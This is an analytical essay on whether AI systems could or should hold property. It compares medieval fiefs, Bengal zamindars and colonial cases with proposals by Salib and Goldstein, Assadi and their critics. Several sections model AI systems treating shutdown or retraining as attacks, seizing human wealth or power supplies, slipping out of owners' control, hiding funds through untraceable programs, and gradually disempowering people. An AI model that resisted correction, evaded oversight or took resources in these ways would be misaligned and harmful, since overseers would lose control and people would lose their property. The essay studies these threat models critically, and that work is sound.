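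### A peculium for software

The Italian legal scholar Ugo Pagallo has proposed a "digital peculium", a fund set aside to cover the obligations of a robot or AI system. People who deal with the system would know how much money backs it, and its owner would know the most she could lose. Izumo compares the idea with the Roman peculium and applies it to a driverless taxi.

The woman could set up something like this by moving $2,000 of her $20,000 into a separate account for her agent. A law on the Roman model would then limit her liability for the agent's purchases to $2,000. Heine and Quintavalla think legislators should borrow from the other remedies too. For example, an owner might be fully liable for the tasks she gave the system, while its producer or programmer might be liable for what it did beyond those tasks.

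A digital *peculium* would give sellers more confidence and might persuade the woman to supervise the agent less. But she could empty the account at any time, and the agent would have no claim to the money. The proposal copies the part of the Roman system that protected creditors and masters.

### Benefices and fiefs

In the older textbook account of medieval Europe, Frankish kings of the eighth and ninth centuries granted land to fighting men as benefices. The holder took the income for as long as he served, and the grant ended when he or the king died. But kings found it hard to remove armed men from land they occupied. Sons succeeded fathers so often that people came to regard succession as a right, and the benefice became a heritable fief. Historians often cited an order of 877, in which Charles the Bald, about to leave for Italy, arranged for counts' sons to succeed fathers who died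 while he was away, subject to his confirmation.

The historian Susan Reynolds attacked this account in *Fiefs and Vassals* (1994). She argued that most early medieval nobles held their land as full, inheritable property, and that they owed a king service because they were his subjects. On her view, the fief as a standard legal category came from professional lawyers of the twelfth century and later, and modern historians projected it onto earlier times. If she is right, many noble families owned their land from the start, rather than first holding it by permission.

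A better-documented case comes from northern Italy. In the 1030s lesser knights rebelled against the archbishop of Milan and other great lords, who had been taking back the knights' benefices. The emperor Conrad II had quarrelled with the archbishop and needed the knights, who were armed and organised, on his side. In 1037, while besieging Milan, he issued an edict that no knight should lose his benefice without proven fault and a judgment by his peers. Sons could inherit, or a grandson or brother if there were no sons. The edict put the knights' claim in writing, and lawyers copied and commented on it for centuries. Reynolds's criticism does not undermine this case, but the case concerns only one kingdom, and many of the knights probably already thought of the land as theirs.

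### The zamindars of Bengal

Zamindars collected rent from the cultivators of Bengal and gave most of it to the ruler. Under the Mughal empire their positions often passed from father to son, but the ruler could remove a zamindar who did not pay. The East India Company took over collecting Bengal's revenue in 1765. In 1772 it began auctioning the right to collect for five years at a time, and many old families lost their positions to higher bidders.

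The auctions produced unreliable revenue from a province that had recently suffered a severe famine. Under the Permanent Settlement of 1793, the governor-general, Lord Cornwallis, declared the zamindars owners of the land, with the right to sell it, mortgage it and leave it to their heirs. He also permanently fixed their payments to the Company at about ten-elevenths of the rent they were expected to collect. Cornwallis hoped secure owners would improve the land and support British rule.

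The zamindars did not win this by force, since the Company had the only large army in Bengal, and in the same period it disbanded the zamindars' armed retainers and took over policing from them. The Company published the new rules as regulations and kept registers of the estates. The cultivators, who also had customary rights, got much less written protection.

Ownership was conditional on payment. If a zamindar missed a deadline, the Company auctioned his estate, and between 1794 and 1807 it sold land that accounted for about two-fifths of the revenue of Bengal and Bihar. The Company needed owners who paid, whichever families they came from. Zamindars who kept their estates did very well, because rents rose over the next century while the payment they owed stayed almost unchanged.

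The settlement made "for ever" with the zamindars lasted until the 1950s. After independence, legislatures in India and East Pakistan abolished the zamindars' estates. The tenants had gained the vote and greatly outnumbered their landlords. When a court in Patna struck down Bihar's law in 1951, India amended its constitution to protect such laws.

Conrad and the Company both gave up a power to revoke because they expected to gain from doing so. The Italian knights could also have hurt Conrad if he had refused, whereas the zamindars kept their land only while the Company, and later the British Crown, found the bargain useful.

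### Which supports an AI system has

An AI system's access would need similar support to last as property does. The table compares the main supports of human property with an AI system's position. The last column describes a hypothetical country where AI systems have the right to own things and make contracts, but no political rights.

| Support | What an AI system has now | What it could gain | What it would lack even with legal rights |
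|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual expectation | Nothing of its own | A record of trade that both sides want to continue | Human owners who see a seizure of its money as a threat to theirs |
| Constitutional limits | Only those that protect its owner or user | Hearings and compensation | A say in whether the limits stay in force |
| Need for the holder's work | Strong protection where people depend on it | More dependence, as people connect it to more systems | Protection against a better or cheaper model |
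| Votes | None, though its users can vote and complain | More people who would lose by its removal | A vote |
| Force | None that it may lawfully use | Control of networks, machines or weapons | A right to use them against the state |
| Exit | Copies of published models that nobody can recall | Money and computers that it could move abroad | A guarantee that other countries would recognise it as an owner |
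| Assets in several countries | Deployments in many places, none of which it owns | Accounts and hardware under several governments | Separate risks, if one company can stop every copy |

People's need for an AI system's work is by far the strongest support it has today. That need kept Claude on some Pentagon systems for seven months, but it protects the role more than whoever fills it. The Pentagon needed software to analyse intelligence but could switch to another system, just as the East India Company needed somebody to collect rent but could replace the zamindar who did it. An AI system may face replacement more often than a zamindar did, because competing companies release new models every few months.

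Like an AI system, a company has no vote, but its shareholders and workers do, and they lose money if a government takes its factory. An AI system that held money for its own purposes might have customers and suppliers who wanted it to keep trading, but they would have less reason to defend its savings. A government could win support by giving those savings to voters.

An AI system would also remain physically dependent on others if the law changed to let it own property. A system that owned a bank balance would still need computers to run on. If it rented them, their owner could end the lease, and even if it bought them, it would need electricity, repairs and replacement chips, which today come mostly from firms that people run. A human owner needs food and shelter too, but can get them from many sources and survive for a while without a supplier's cooperation.

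### Salib and Goldstein's conflict game

The most developed argument for letting AI systems own property is that it would make people safer. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) propose that capable AI systems should be able to make contracts, own property and sue people who injure them. They mean systems that can carry out long-term plans, have some goals people do not share, and are strong enough to threaten people but not certain to defeat them.

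They treat humans and AI systems as two players, each of which can attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking includes shutting a system down or retraining it, so what a company would regard as routine maintenance counts as an attack on the system's goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AIs attack** | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AIs leave humans alone** | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

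Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. Attacking yields 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side holds back, and 1,000 instead of nothing if the other side attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although both would have preferred peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma, the standard example of a game in which two rational players end up worse off than they could have been.

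A right not to be deleted would be a fragile solution. In Salib and Goldstein's version, people still make AI systems work for human goals but treat them less badly. An AI system that obeys gets a payoff of 1,500, while humans get 3,500. Obeying is better for the AI system than attacking, which would bring it only 1,000. The AI systems need more than 1,000 to obey, and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the systems alone. There is enough to satisfy both if a one-sided attack yields 5,000, but not if it yields 3,999. People would also be tempted to withdraw the right later, since everything it gives the AI systems comes from humans.

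Trade can make both sides richer. Take a sale in which each party gets 3 if both perform and 1 if neither does. Without enforceable contracts, a party that cheats an honest partner gets 5 and leaves the partner with nothing, so both cheat. If a court makes the cheat pay damages, cheating yields only 2, and both perform. An AI system that supplied a vaccine in return for computing time would need property rights as well as enforceable contracts, because its owner could otherwise take whatever it earned. It would also need a right to sue for injury, because people could otherwise threaten to destroy it unless it accepted their terms.

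A single sale earns each side 3, and an attack is worth 5,000. But the parties can keep trading unless an attack ends the game, and after 1,667 sales each side has earned 5,001.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just mean more rounds. This is true only when the discount is small. If each round is worth a fraction *d* less than the one before, even an endless series of sales is worth no more than 3/*d*, which exceeds 5,000 only when *d* is below 0.0006. With one sale a day and a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, trade still beats attack. But attack becomes the better choice if there is also more than about a 16 per cent chance each year that trade will end for some other reason, such as the AI systems no longer needing human labour. The payoffs are invented, so the 16 per cent is only an illustration, but it shows that the argument works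 only if both sides expect to trade for a long time.

Salib and Goldstein cite studies of people as evidence for a link between trade and peace. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence. In a randomised trial, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. Both results are encouraging, but the traders in these studies could also rely on relatives, neighbours and fellow voters, which an AI system could not.

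### Whether people could keep the promise

Salib and Goldstein think people could credibly promise to respect these rights, because they would lose the gains from trade by breaking the promise. Foreign companies and immigrants generally keep their property even though they cannot vote, and Salib and Goldstein explain this the same way, arguing that a government that took everything would destroy the trade it benefits from. The record of expropriation partly supports them. Developing countries left most foreign firms alone, but many of these countries took over mines and oil fields.

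Humans also have conflicting interests. A company that seized its own AI system's savings would keep all the money, while the distrust this caused would harm everyone who traded with AI systems. Salib and Goldstein rely on law to solve this problem. Judges and police would protect AI systems' rights by default, and changing the law would take time. But a legislature could still repeal those rights, and several American states have already passed laws against AI personhood.

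Even if the rights stay in force, the game has two stable outcomes, one in which both sides trade and one in which both attack. Each side does what it expects the other to do. Let *V* be the value of long-run trade and *p* the chance, as the AI system sees it, that people will keep trading. Trading is then worth *pV* to the system, and attacking is worth 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Trading is better only if *p* is greater than 1,000/(*V* − 4,000). If trade is worth 5,001, the system must be 99.9 per cent sure that people will keep trading. If trade is worth 10,000, it needs to be only about 17 per cent sure. Trading can therefore be the better choice even when the system has considerable distrust of people, provided the gains from trade are large enough.

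Salib and Goldstein suggest granting the rights early, while people can still easily control AI systems. People would then be giving up profits they could have kept, which is better evidence of their intentions than a bare promise. One worry is that early rights would be hard to withdraw. Salib and Goldstein reply that if an AI system did something terrible, people would unite against it, and the rights would probably not stop them.

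This reply weakens the promise. An AI system that can plan strategically could also foresee that people would cancel its rights in an emergency, and it might expect them to define an emergency broadly. It would help to have a narrower exception that lists the offences in advance and applies only to the systems that committed them. But a narrower exception would be harder to keep to in a panic, as the Canadian government's freezing of protesters' accounts suggests.

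The property would come with heavy conditions in any case. Salib and Goldstein would deny AI systems the right to copy themselves freely or improve their abilities, and would give them little privacy. The systems might have to report how they used their computing power, and they could lose money or the right to trade if they broke the rules. Like a zamindar, an AI system could own something and still lose it for failing to meet an obligation. These conditions may be reasonable precautions, but they give people many grounds for revoking the property.

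The bargain fails if AI systems no longer gain from it. A system short of chips might pay people to maintain its servers. But if it were short of energy, it would compete with people for the resource it needed most, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to take the power supply and let people starve. A system powerful enough to win a conflict with almost no losses would also have no reason to keep the peace.

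### AI systems with no traceable owner

An AI system might also slip out of its owner's control without anybody granting it rights. In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, the law professor Frank Fagan (2026) imagines a program that gathers news, emails it to subscribers and collects their payments. If the record of its owner were lost, the program could keep publishing and paying its bills, and nobody would know whom to tax.

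If someone can trace an AI system to its creator, Fagan would apply accession, the rule that gives a newborn calf to the owner of the cow. Suppose a company builds a program to look for gaps between existing patents, and the program, without being told to, sets up a second business that sells medical software. Fagan would give that business to the company, even if the law allowed a business with no human owners or managers. Otherwise companies would have less reason to invest in such programs.

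Accession cannot settle who owns a system that nobody can trace. Fagan would still apply a version of it to a system on a firm's private server, which would go to the firm. A system in the cloud would belong to the first person to gain decrypted access and take control, as a wild animal belongs to the hunter who catches it. Lawmakers would have to change anti-hacking laws to permit this. Where capture costs more than the system is worth, a government or charity could offer a bounty. If a system were worth $50,000 to a new owner and cost $80,000 to capture, for example, a bounty of just over $30,000 would make the attempt worthwhile.

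Under these rules, an AI system that lost its owner would not become an owner itself. Whoever took it first could claim it, along with whatever it controlled. The system might still keep its money for years without legal title by making it hard to find, just as criminals keep nearly all of theirs.

Fagan considers whether legal personhood would solve the problem, since the system could then pay its own taxes and damages. He thinks it would not, because the system could create more untraceable programs that earn the money and secretly pass it back. This is a serious difficulty for Salib and Goldstein too, because fines deter an AI system only if a court can find both the system and its assets. Their limits on copying and privacy would help, but only with systems that had not already escaped supervision.

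### Holders with interests of their own

Slaves, knights and zamindars wanted things for themselves, and they had relatives and friends who might help them. An AI system may have neither interests nor allies. Heine and Quintavalla accept the first part of this objection, writing that slaves, unlike AI systems, were persons who could think and feel. They use Roman law only as a guide to dividing risk between owners and outsiders.

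The objection is strong against the idea that a *peculium* could lead to AI property. A Roman master left the fund alone because the slave worked harder in the hope of keeping it or buying his freedom. If an AI system works just as well without a balance, its owner gets no extra work from it by letting it keep one. She may still set money aside to reassure sellers, but she has no reason to give up the power to take it back.

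Salib and Goldstein's argument requires only that an AI system pursue goals and respond to incentives, which people can test by watching what it does. Such a system could value computing time as a means to its goal, whether or not it experienced anything. If it does have experiences, ending its access might also wrong it, but philosophers disagree about what would give an AI system interests that matter morally. Salib and Goldstein set that question aside.

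The Italian knights allied with one another because any of them might have been the next to lose his land. Salib and Goldstein suggest that many copies of an AI system with identical goals might act as a single party, which would be a closer alliance than any family's. But the copies would have to be able to coordinate, and the company that runs them may be able to stop them all at once.

People can also defend an AI system's access even if the system has no interests of its own. Subscribers got GPT-4o back within days because they wanted it. If people come to depend on such systems, legislators may well make the access harder to withdraw, but the right would probably belong to the people who asked for it. For instance, a hospital might win a guarantee of two years' notice before its vendor withdraws a diagnostic model, and the hospital would enforce that guarantee.

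People would need a reason to prefer that an AI system hold the right itself. Salib and Goldstein offer one for systems that pursue their own goals and could do great damage if people tried to stop them. That reason does not apply to the woman's shopping agent, as long as the agent only runs her errands and she can switch it off safely.

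## Whether human property would hold in an economy run by AI systems

Salib and Goldstein's bargain holds only while AI systems want something from people, such as their labour. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argues that human property could be secure without this condition. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI laboratories. He imagines a time when human labour is worthless and people live on income from land and shares. He argues that AI systems that own property would still leave people's property alone, because each would see a seizure as a warning that its own might be taken next. His critics reply that AI systems could respect one another's property without respecting anyone else's.

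### Why nobody takes Alaska

Assadi estimates Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, at roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would win any war that followed. He accepts that other Americans care about Alaskans, but thinks the main reason nobody seizes Alaska's wealth is that doing so would destroy trust in property everywhere. An owner in Oregon would wonder which state came next, and would work and invest less.

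Even a slight fear of further seizures would make the seizure a bad deal. American households own about $170 trillion, so seizing Alaska's wealth would make the others about 0.6 per cent richer. By the formula V = y / (r + h(1 − c)), with a discount rate of 5 per cent and no compensation, a new yearly risk of seizure of only 0.03 per cent would cut the value of everything they own by 0.6 per cent, enough to cancel the gain.

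The same reasoning applies to people in an AI economy. Suppose people own a share *s* of all wealth and AI systems own the rest. Taking it all would raise the systems' holdings from 1 − *s* to 1, but a new yearly risk *h* of further seizures would multiply the value of the whole by r / (r + h). The systems lose by the seizure if *h* is greater than r × s / (1 − s). At a discount rate of 5 per cent, the thresholds are these:

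| Share of all wealth that people own | Yearly risk of further seizures above which taking it does not pay |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5% |
| 10% | 0.56% |
| 1% | 0.05% |

People would be safest when they owned little, because seizing a small amount would not be worth even a slight loss of trust. The calculation leaves out losses from a fight and any fall in production, both of which would make seizure less worthwhile. But it also assumes that AI systems would fear for their own property after a seizure of human property, which Assadi's critics deny.

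### What War Communism destroyed

Assadi's main evidence that mass seizure ruins an economy is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The government nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned peasants' crops and banned private trade. In episode 48 of AXRP, a podcast about AI safety, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80 per cent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 per cent, and that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 per cent of their people.

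Economic historians agree about the scale of the disaster, though some of it came before the policy. Harrison and Markevich (2012), in *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922*, call the Civil War period the greatest economic disaster of Russia's twentieth century. By their estimates, three years of war with Germany had already left average incomes up to 20 per cent below their pre-war level by 1917, and output per head then halved in two years. Half of the decline in large-scale industry came in 1918, before the heaviest fighting, and the decline was worst in the nationalised sectors. They conclude that confiscation did more damage than the fighting. Peasants also had no reason to grow a surplus they expected to lose, and three bad harvests, caused partly by war and weather, ended in the famine of 1921.

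The history supports Assadi on the main point, although his figures combine the effects of confiscation with those of two wars. It fits his conclusion less well, because the Bolsheviks took property from people whose work the economy needed. Governments have sometimes taken property from people who merely collected rent, with much better results. Between 1947 and 1950 Japan, under American occupation, made landlords sell most of their tenanted land at prices that inflation had made almost worthless. The share of farmland worked by tenants fell from about 46 per cent to about 10 per cent. Manufacturers went on investing, and the economy grew fast for two decades. The expropriation was not total, since landlords kept their houses and a small plot, but it suggests that taking property from one group does not always scare other owners out of investing.

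### Owners who produce nothing

Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, put a similar objection to Assadi. The objection is that property rights are valuable because they help people who do useful work to coordinate and invest. If people do no useful work, AI systems could exclude them and keep property rights for everybody else. A system that still did useful work would have no reason to expect to be excluded next, because it would obviously differ from the people who had been.

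Assadi answered that no AI system stays economically useful forever. He imagined three kinds of AI, A, B and C, in order of increasing capability. The A systems still earn wages after people have stopped, but they too will eventually be obsolete and have savings but no work. If they have helped to establish that others may take property from those who are no longer useful, they will then be in the same position that people were in. He also suggested, though his argument does not depend on it, that some AI systems might want to retire.

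Assadi anticipated the reply that upgrades could keep AI systems useful for ever, and asked why people could not be upgraded too, for instance as digital copies of their brains. Filan thought people would be harder to upgrade, because engineers can design AI systems with upgrades in mind but the brain was not designed that way. They also considered a group of AI systems so capable that they would never become obsolete. If this group did 60 per cent of the work and weaker AI systems did the rest, Assadi thought, seizing human property might frighten the weaker systems into a general strike. Filan pointed out that the strong systems could take over the weak ones' computers and run copies of themselves there, an incentive that human conquerors have never had. Assadi replied that the weak systems could destroy the computers first.

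The answer from obsolescence is a good one for systems that save, but a system that spends its wages on its goal as soon as it earns them would have little left to lose when its work ran out. It also matters whose property a system expects its successors to take. An ageing AI system might reasonably expect newer ones, perhaps built by the same company from the same model, to spare it and still take from people. Most German homeowners expected the decrees against Jews to apply only to Jews, and as far as their houses were concerned they were right. Assadi appeals to the opposite experience of Martin Niemöller, a Lutheran pastor who at first supported Hitler and turned against the regime when it targeted members of his own congregation.

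Filan raised a second difficulty, which Assadi found somewhat concerning. Even if seizing human property is a mistake for every AI system, one of them may make it, and after the first seizure the others have less reason to hold back. Filan supposed that each system had a 0.5 per cent chance of starting. With 200 independent systems, the chance that at least one would start is about 63 per cent. Assadi hopes the others would police any system that did, since its example would leave them all worse off.

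### Many systems, slow change and imperfect coordination

Assadi's argument needs many AI systems, because a single one that could beat everybody would have no one to fear. He gives a 5 to 10 per cent chance to a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster. Whether one happens depends on how many times software efficiency doubles whenever total research effort doubles. Each doubling comes sooner than the last if that number is above one, but progress peters out if it is below one. Assadi thinks it is about as likely as not that the number has exceeded one in recent years. But recent efficiency gains also depended on growing supplies of chips and data, which could not grow nearly as fast during an explosion.

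His argument also depends on the change being gradual, so that AI systems spend years working, trading and saving alongside people under the same laws. He expects gradual change because AI systems' skills are uneven. When he wrote, they could solve olympiad problems but had trouble booking a flight. That example was soon out of date, and the faster such gaps close, the less time AI systems will have to come to depend on human institutions.

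The last condition is that AI systems continue to have trouble coordinating, since property rights are a remedy for that trouble. Two rational parties can fail to agree because neither can prove what it knows, or because neither can bind itself to keep its word. Some writers expect AI systems to solve both problems by showing each other their code, or by jointly building a "treaty bot" that enforces their agreements. Assadi answers that neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and that one party could hide a back door in the bot. He does not think a large difference in the ability to coordinate is enough to make owners unsafe. For example, Amazon coordinates hundreds of thousands of people but doesn't take the cart of a man who sells ice cream alone on the beach.

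Assadi thinks that denying AI systems property would be more dangerous than granting it, because denial would give them a common grievance and make "AI against humans" the natural division. He mentions the killing of the French in Haiti in 1804, after the slave revolt. He puts the risk of something like extinction or human slavery at 5 to 10 per cent even if people followed his advice, and perhaps twice as high if they did not. Property for AI systems would not protect humans from a single system that outgrows all the rest, which is the case that worries other writers most.

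### "Entries in government databases"

Simon Lermen thinks the whole approach mistakes what property is. He calls property rights "entries in government databases" that people routinely ignore, and argues that some owner, state or other organisation must always enforce them with force. A superintelligent AI system would have more force than any of them. Lermen asks whether a chief executive who had secretly made such a system loyal to himself would step down because the board had a legal right to dismiss him. He adds that a far cleverer party might not need to break the law, since it could get people to sign everything away.

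Lermen accepts that many AI systems might recognise one another's claims, because countries often find they lose less by following international law than by going to war. But Lermen argues that people would not be parties to that agreement, any more than dogs are parties to human contracts. This directly challenges Assadi's argument. Assadi shows why AI systems would want a stable rule about who owns what, but a rule that covers only AI systems is just as stable as one that covers everybody.

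Assadi replies that most natural divisions in the world never lead to war, and that coalitions of people and AI systems may be likelier than a coalition of AI systems alone. Much would depend on how mixed the economy is. If an AI system had lent the woman money against her house, it would lose its security when another system seized the house. If people and AI systems held shares in the same company, striking the human shareholders from the register would unsettle everyone who relied on it. The Mexican bankers under Díaz were safe for much the same reason, since robbing them would have robbed the politicians on their boards. A separate AI economy, with its own banks and registers, would lack these shared interests.

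At the end of 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked in *Capital in the 22nd Century* who would be rich once machines could do all work. They note that owners of capital have historically received 20 to 40 per cent of income in rich countries, and that workers get the rest because machines are of little use without them. They argue that once robots can replace every worker, nearly all income will go to the robots' owners, and the families that start richest and save most will pull ever further ahead. They therefore want a globally coordinated progressive tax on capital.

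Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to the premise that human legal titles would bind a superintelligence. He compared relying on them to showing the ocean a crayoned claim of ownership. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, agreed that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises, but he listed others they had left unstated: people must survive, still own most of the capital, understand it well enough to control it, and have their claims respected at any scale, even when they claim whole galaxies. He also argued that AI systems could hardly do business without owning things, but that if they could own things, they would eventually own nearly everything. If people lost their wealth too slowly, he expected the systems to combine and take it, as has often happened to rich groups without power. The thresholds above support this expectation, because the larger the human share,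 the more the systems would gain by taking it.

Trammell and Patel had written that they only wanted to explore what follows if capital drives growth, so some of these replies concern a claim they did not make. They do suggest that people without work might keep some power, because real power can come from being able to destroy as well as from being necessary for production. Filan similarly told Assadi that the more valuable the AI systems' property became, the more damage a losing side could do. This would restore some of the balance that the hawk-dove game requires, but only if AI systems could not protect their property from sabotage, and they might be much better at security than people are.

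### Whether AI systems will follow published rules

The blogger Scott Alexander argues that human property could survive, though he considers this one of several possibilities. He agrees with Lermen that nobody will own anything if AI systems pursue their own goals against people's wishes. But AI companies are now trying to make their systems follow published rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. Under these rules, a model should serve its users, obey the law and defer to its developer, much as a good remote worker would. If the companies succeed, Alexander thinks there may be too little time between AI that behaves like a good remote worker and superintelligence for anyone to replace the rules. Officials would then ask obedient AI systems how to get through the transition safely, and the new economy would grow out of the old one, with money still in it.

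Lermen does not think a chief executive could easily rewrite the rules for personal gain. The executive would need to replace the staff who train the models with loyal and very competent people, retrain every important model over several months, and hope that no employee told the government. His objection is to the rules themselves. Companies wrote them for chatbots, and a model that follows them in situations like those in its training may not follow them when it could take over. OpenAI's rules also tell models not to act as enforcers of the law, which makes them a poor basis for expecting models to defend property.

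In an earlier essay, *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Alexander gave a reason why AI systems would not redistribute everything out of kindness. Companies and governments each gain by telling their AI systems to obey them, so neither is likely to tell the systems to follow their own moral judgment. But he also thought it quite likely that governments would stay in control and that voters would tax away the fortunes of people who never worked and never died, in which case the largest holdings would be lost even though the legal order survived.

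Alexander's account of how property stays safe is almost the opposite of Assadi's. In it, AI systems remain delegates without property or ambitions, and people's holdings are safe because the systems do as they are told. Assadi told Filan that if this works, there is little need to let AI systems own anything. He still wants to keep the rights in reserve, because he expects the aims of AI systems to drift as later generations replace the first.

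### Tasmania, the Cherokee and British India

Both sides appeal to what happened when strong societies met much weaker ones. Lermen asks why the Spanish would not just take the Aztecs' gold. Assadi observes that members of the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles. Hernán Cortés did take the gold, but he also granted Isabel Moctezuma, the emperor's daughter, the tribute and labour of the town of Tacuba. The Spanish were few and needed people the Mexicans already obeyed.

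Assadi regards Tasmania as the clearest case of a total seizure that benefited the people who carried it out. British settlers arrived in 1803 on an island with several thousand inhabitants, whom the sea had cut off from Australia for about 12,000 years. Assadi's claim that the settlers could not negotiate, because the Tasmanians had no government, is too simple. At the end of 1831 George Augustus Robinson, an agent of the colony, persuaded the last fighting bands to lay down their arms, apparently by promising that they could return to their country. The colony instead held about 200 survivors on Flinders Island, where most of them died within fifteen years. Thousands of Tasmanians today are descended from the island's original inhabitants, many through women who lived with seal hunters on the islands of Bass Strait, although people often say that the original Tasmanians died out.

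The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi, because they had joined the system. By the 1820s many of them ran farms like their white neighbours', some with slaves. They had treaties with the United States, a written constitution and a newspaper. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832) the Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia still gave the land to white citizens by lottery. In 1838 the army began to drive some 16,000 Cherokee west, and about 4,000 are thought to have died on the journey. White landowners had no reason to see this as a precedent for taking their own farms.

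Assadi blames Andrew Jackson's racism and says the removal was irrational, since other tribes learned not to trust the United States and fought harder. It may have been irrational for the country as a whole, but the Georgians who won land in the lottery kept the gain, while soldiers and settlers further west bore much of the harm, so those who wanted the seizure could still profit from it. Assadi prefers Thomas Jefferson's earlier policy of teaching the Cherokee to farm more intensively and then acquiring the land they no longer needed. Cherokee title was hardly secure under that policy either. In an 1803 letter, Jefferson hoped that influential Indians would run up debts at the government's trading posts, because they would then give up land to pay them. This is an early example of what Lermen fears, that a stronger party will use validly signed agreements to get what it wants.

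British India supports Assadi better. The British had been annexing princely states until the rebellion of 1857 nearly ended their rule. In 1858 Queen Victoria promised to respect the princes' rights, and her government then found them useful allies. More than 500 princes kept their states, which covered about two-fifths of the country, until independence. The princes' protection did not last long after that. India's army took Hyderabad, the richest state, in 1948, and in 1971 India ended the pensions it had guaranteed to the princes.

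The technology gap between the two sides explains less here than Assadi suggests. The Cherokee were much closer to their neighbours in technology and law than the Tasmanians were, and lost their land anyway. India and Mexico differed from Tasmania and Georgia in what the stronger side wanted. In India and Mexico it wanted taxes, soldiers and labour, and it needed the local people and their rulers to supply them. In Tasmania and Georgia settlers wanted the land without the people on it. An AI system that wanted human customers or officials would resemble the British in Bengal. One that wanted only sites for data centres and power plants would be more like a sheep farmer in Tasmania. The disputants happened to choose these few cases, and the conquerors in all of them were human, so the cases are no basis for estimating a probability.

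### Owners who keep title and lose power

The Indian princes kept their palaces but no longer controlled their foreign relations or, in practice, their armies. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, thinks human owners in general could similarly lose control without anybody taking anything from them.

Part of Millidge's argument is arithmetic. Suppose that in each round of growth, 99 per cent of wealth stays with the original owners and their investments, and 1 per cent passes to newcomers. After *n* rounds the original owners have a share of 0.99ⁿ, which falls to half after about 69 rounds and to a tenth after about 229. Their share halves in about 69 years if a round lasts a year, but in less than six years if growth is so fast that a round lasts a month. They need not become poorer. If the economy grows by 10 per cent a round, they will be about 360 times as rich after 69 rounds, even though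 their share has halved.

Millidge gives several reasons why wealth would pass to newcomers. New industries need new kinds of capital, and nobody can buy a share of every start-up before it succeeds. Investors cannot tell the most a new business would pay them, so some of the gain stays with whoever runs it. Managers also know far more about a company than its shareholders do, and AI managers would know even more and work faster. People might stop directing the economy long before they owned only a small part of it.

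Human owners can lose their share of property to AI systems only if those systems can own things. Under present law, whatever an AI system earns belongs to the person or company behind it, so a newcomer's gain still goes to humans, though different ones. Assadi's proposal would let AI systems own property, and he told AXRP that he expects them to control most of it eventually. Giving AI systems property may make them less inclined to seize what people have, but it may also let people's share of the total shrink.

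Millidge draws a comparison with the landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and control of the state but lost its leading place over one or two centuries. Britain fits this pattern. In the 1870s, a century after the first cotton mills, a few thousand families still owned well over half the land. Their decline came mostly afterwards, when cheap American grain lowered farm rents, though courts kept enforcing their titles to the land throughout.

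The causes of the aristocracy's decline fit the comparison less well. Some landowners invested in the new economy. The Duke of Bridgewater built a canal to carry his coal in the 1760s, and the Marquesses of Bute grew rich on the docks of Cardiff. New industry reduced the aristocracy's share of wealth, but politics caused much of the rest of the decline. Reforms between 1832 and 1884 gave the vote to most men, the government began to tax large estates heavily at death from 1894, and the House of Lords lost its veto over most laws in 1911. These measures came from people outside the aristocracy, who had become necessary as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems took that role, human owners would face newcomers more capable than any industrialist. But AI systems do not vote, so some of the pressure that brought the aristocrats down would be missing unless the systems gained political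 influence in another way.

Jan Kulveit and other researchers call a slow loss of influence of this kind gradual disempowerment. Kulveit expects people to lose control of the state as their share of capital and useful force falls towards zero. Trammell and Ho (*Controlling the capital after AGI*, 2026) think this may be too fatalistic, since every rich country already supports many people whose labour it does not value highly, including the old and the disabled. But old people in democracies can vote, and workers have a reason to support them because nearly all workers expect to grow old. An AI system would share the workers' reason only if Assadi is right about obsolescence.

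Trammell and Ho rank ways of sharing an AI economy's wealth by how much control they give ordinary people. A basic income gives people cash, but a say over the capital only through the governments they elect. A sovereign wealth fund makes the state a shareholder on their behalf. "Universal basic capital" gives each person shares, with votes and dividends that do not pass through the state. The option that gives the most control adds a kill switch, which would let an owner shut down or even destroy a particular piece of equipment. Trammell and Ho admit that this may sound cartoonish and would be very risky for critical infrastructure. But it would give owners something close to possession, and a way to strike when they had no labour left to withhold.

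### When AI systems keep the ledgers

A kill switch makes sense only if owners can no longer rely on the people who now carry out their instructions. If AI systems ran the woman's bank, the share depository and the land registry, and did the work of judges and police, she would still have title to her house and a claim to her $20,000. But Lee's point that people start with nearly all the resources would be weaker, because AI systems would already be operating those resources.

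| | Her AI agent's access today | Her savings today | Her savings if AI systems ran the bank, courts and police |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the legal claim | She does | She does | She does |
| Who runs the ledger | Bank staff, with computers | Bank staff, with computers | AI systems |
| Who can stop payments | She, the bank and the agent's vendor | The bank, or a government that orders it to | The AI systems, and anybody they still obey |
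| What the holder can do about it | Nothing | Complain, sue and vote | The same, if AI systems act on the result |

In this world she would depend on the AI systems much as her agent now depends on her and the bank. She could not even be sure of cancelling the agent's credential, since cancellation works only if the bank's systems accept it. She would still have legal title to the money and the AI systems would have none, but the ability to end someone else's control of it would have moved to them.

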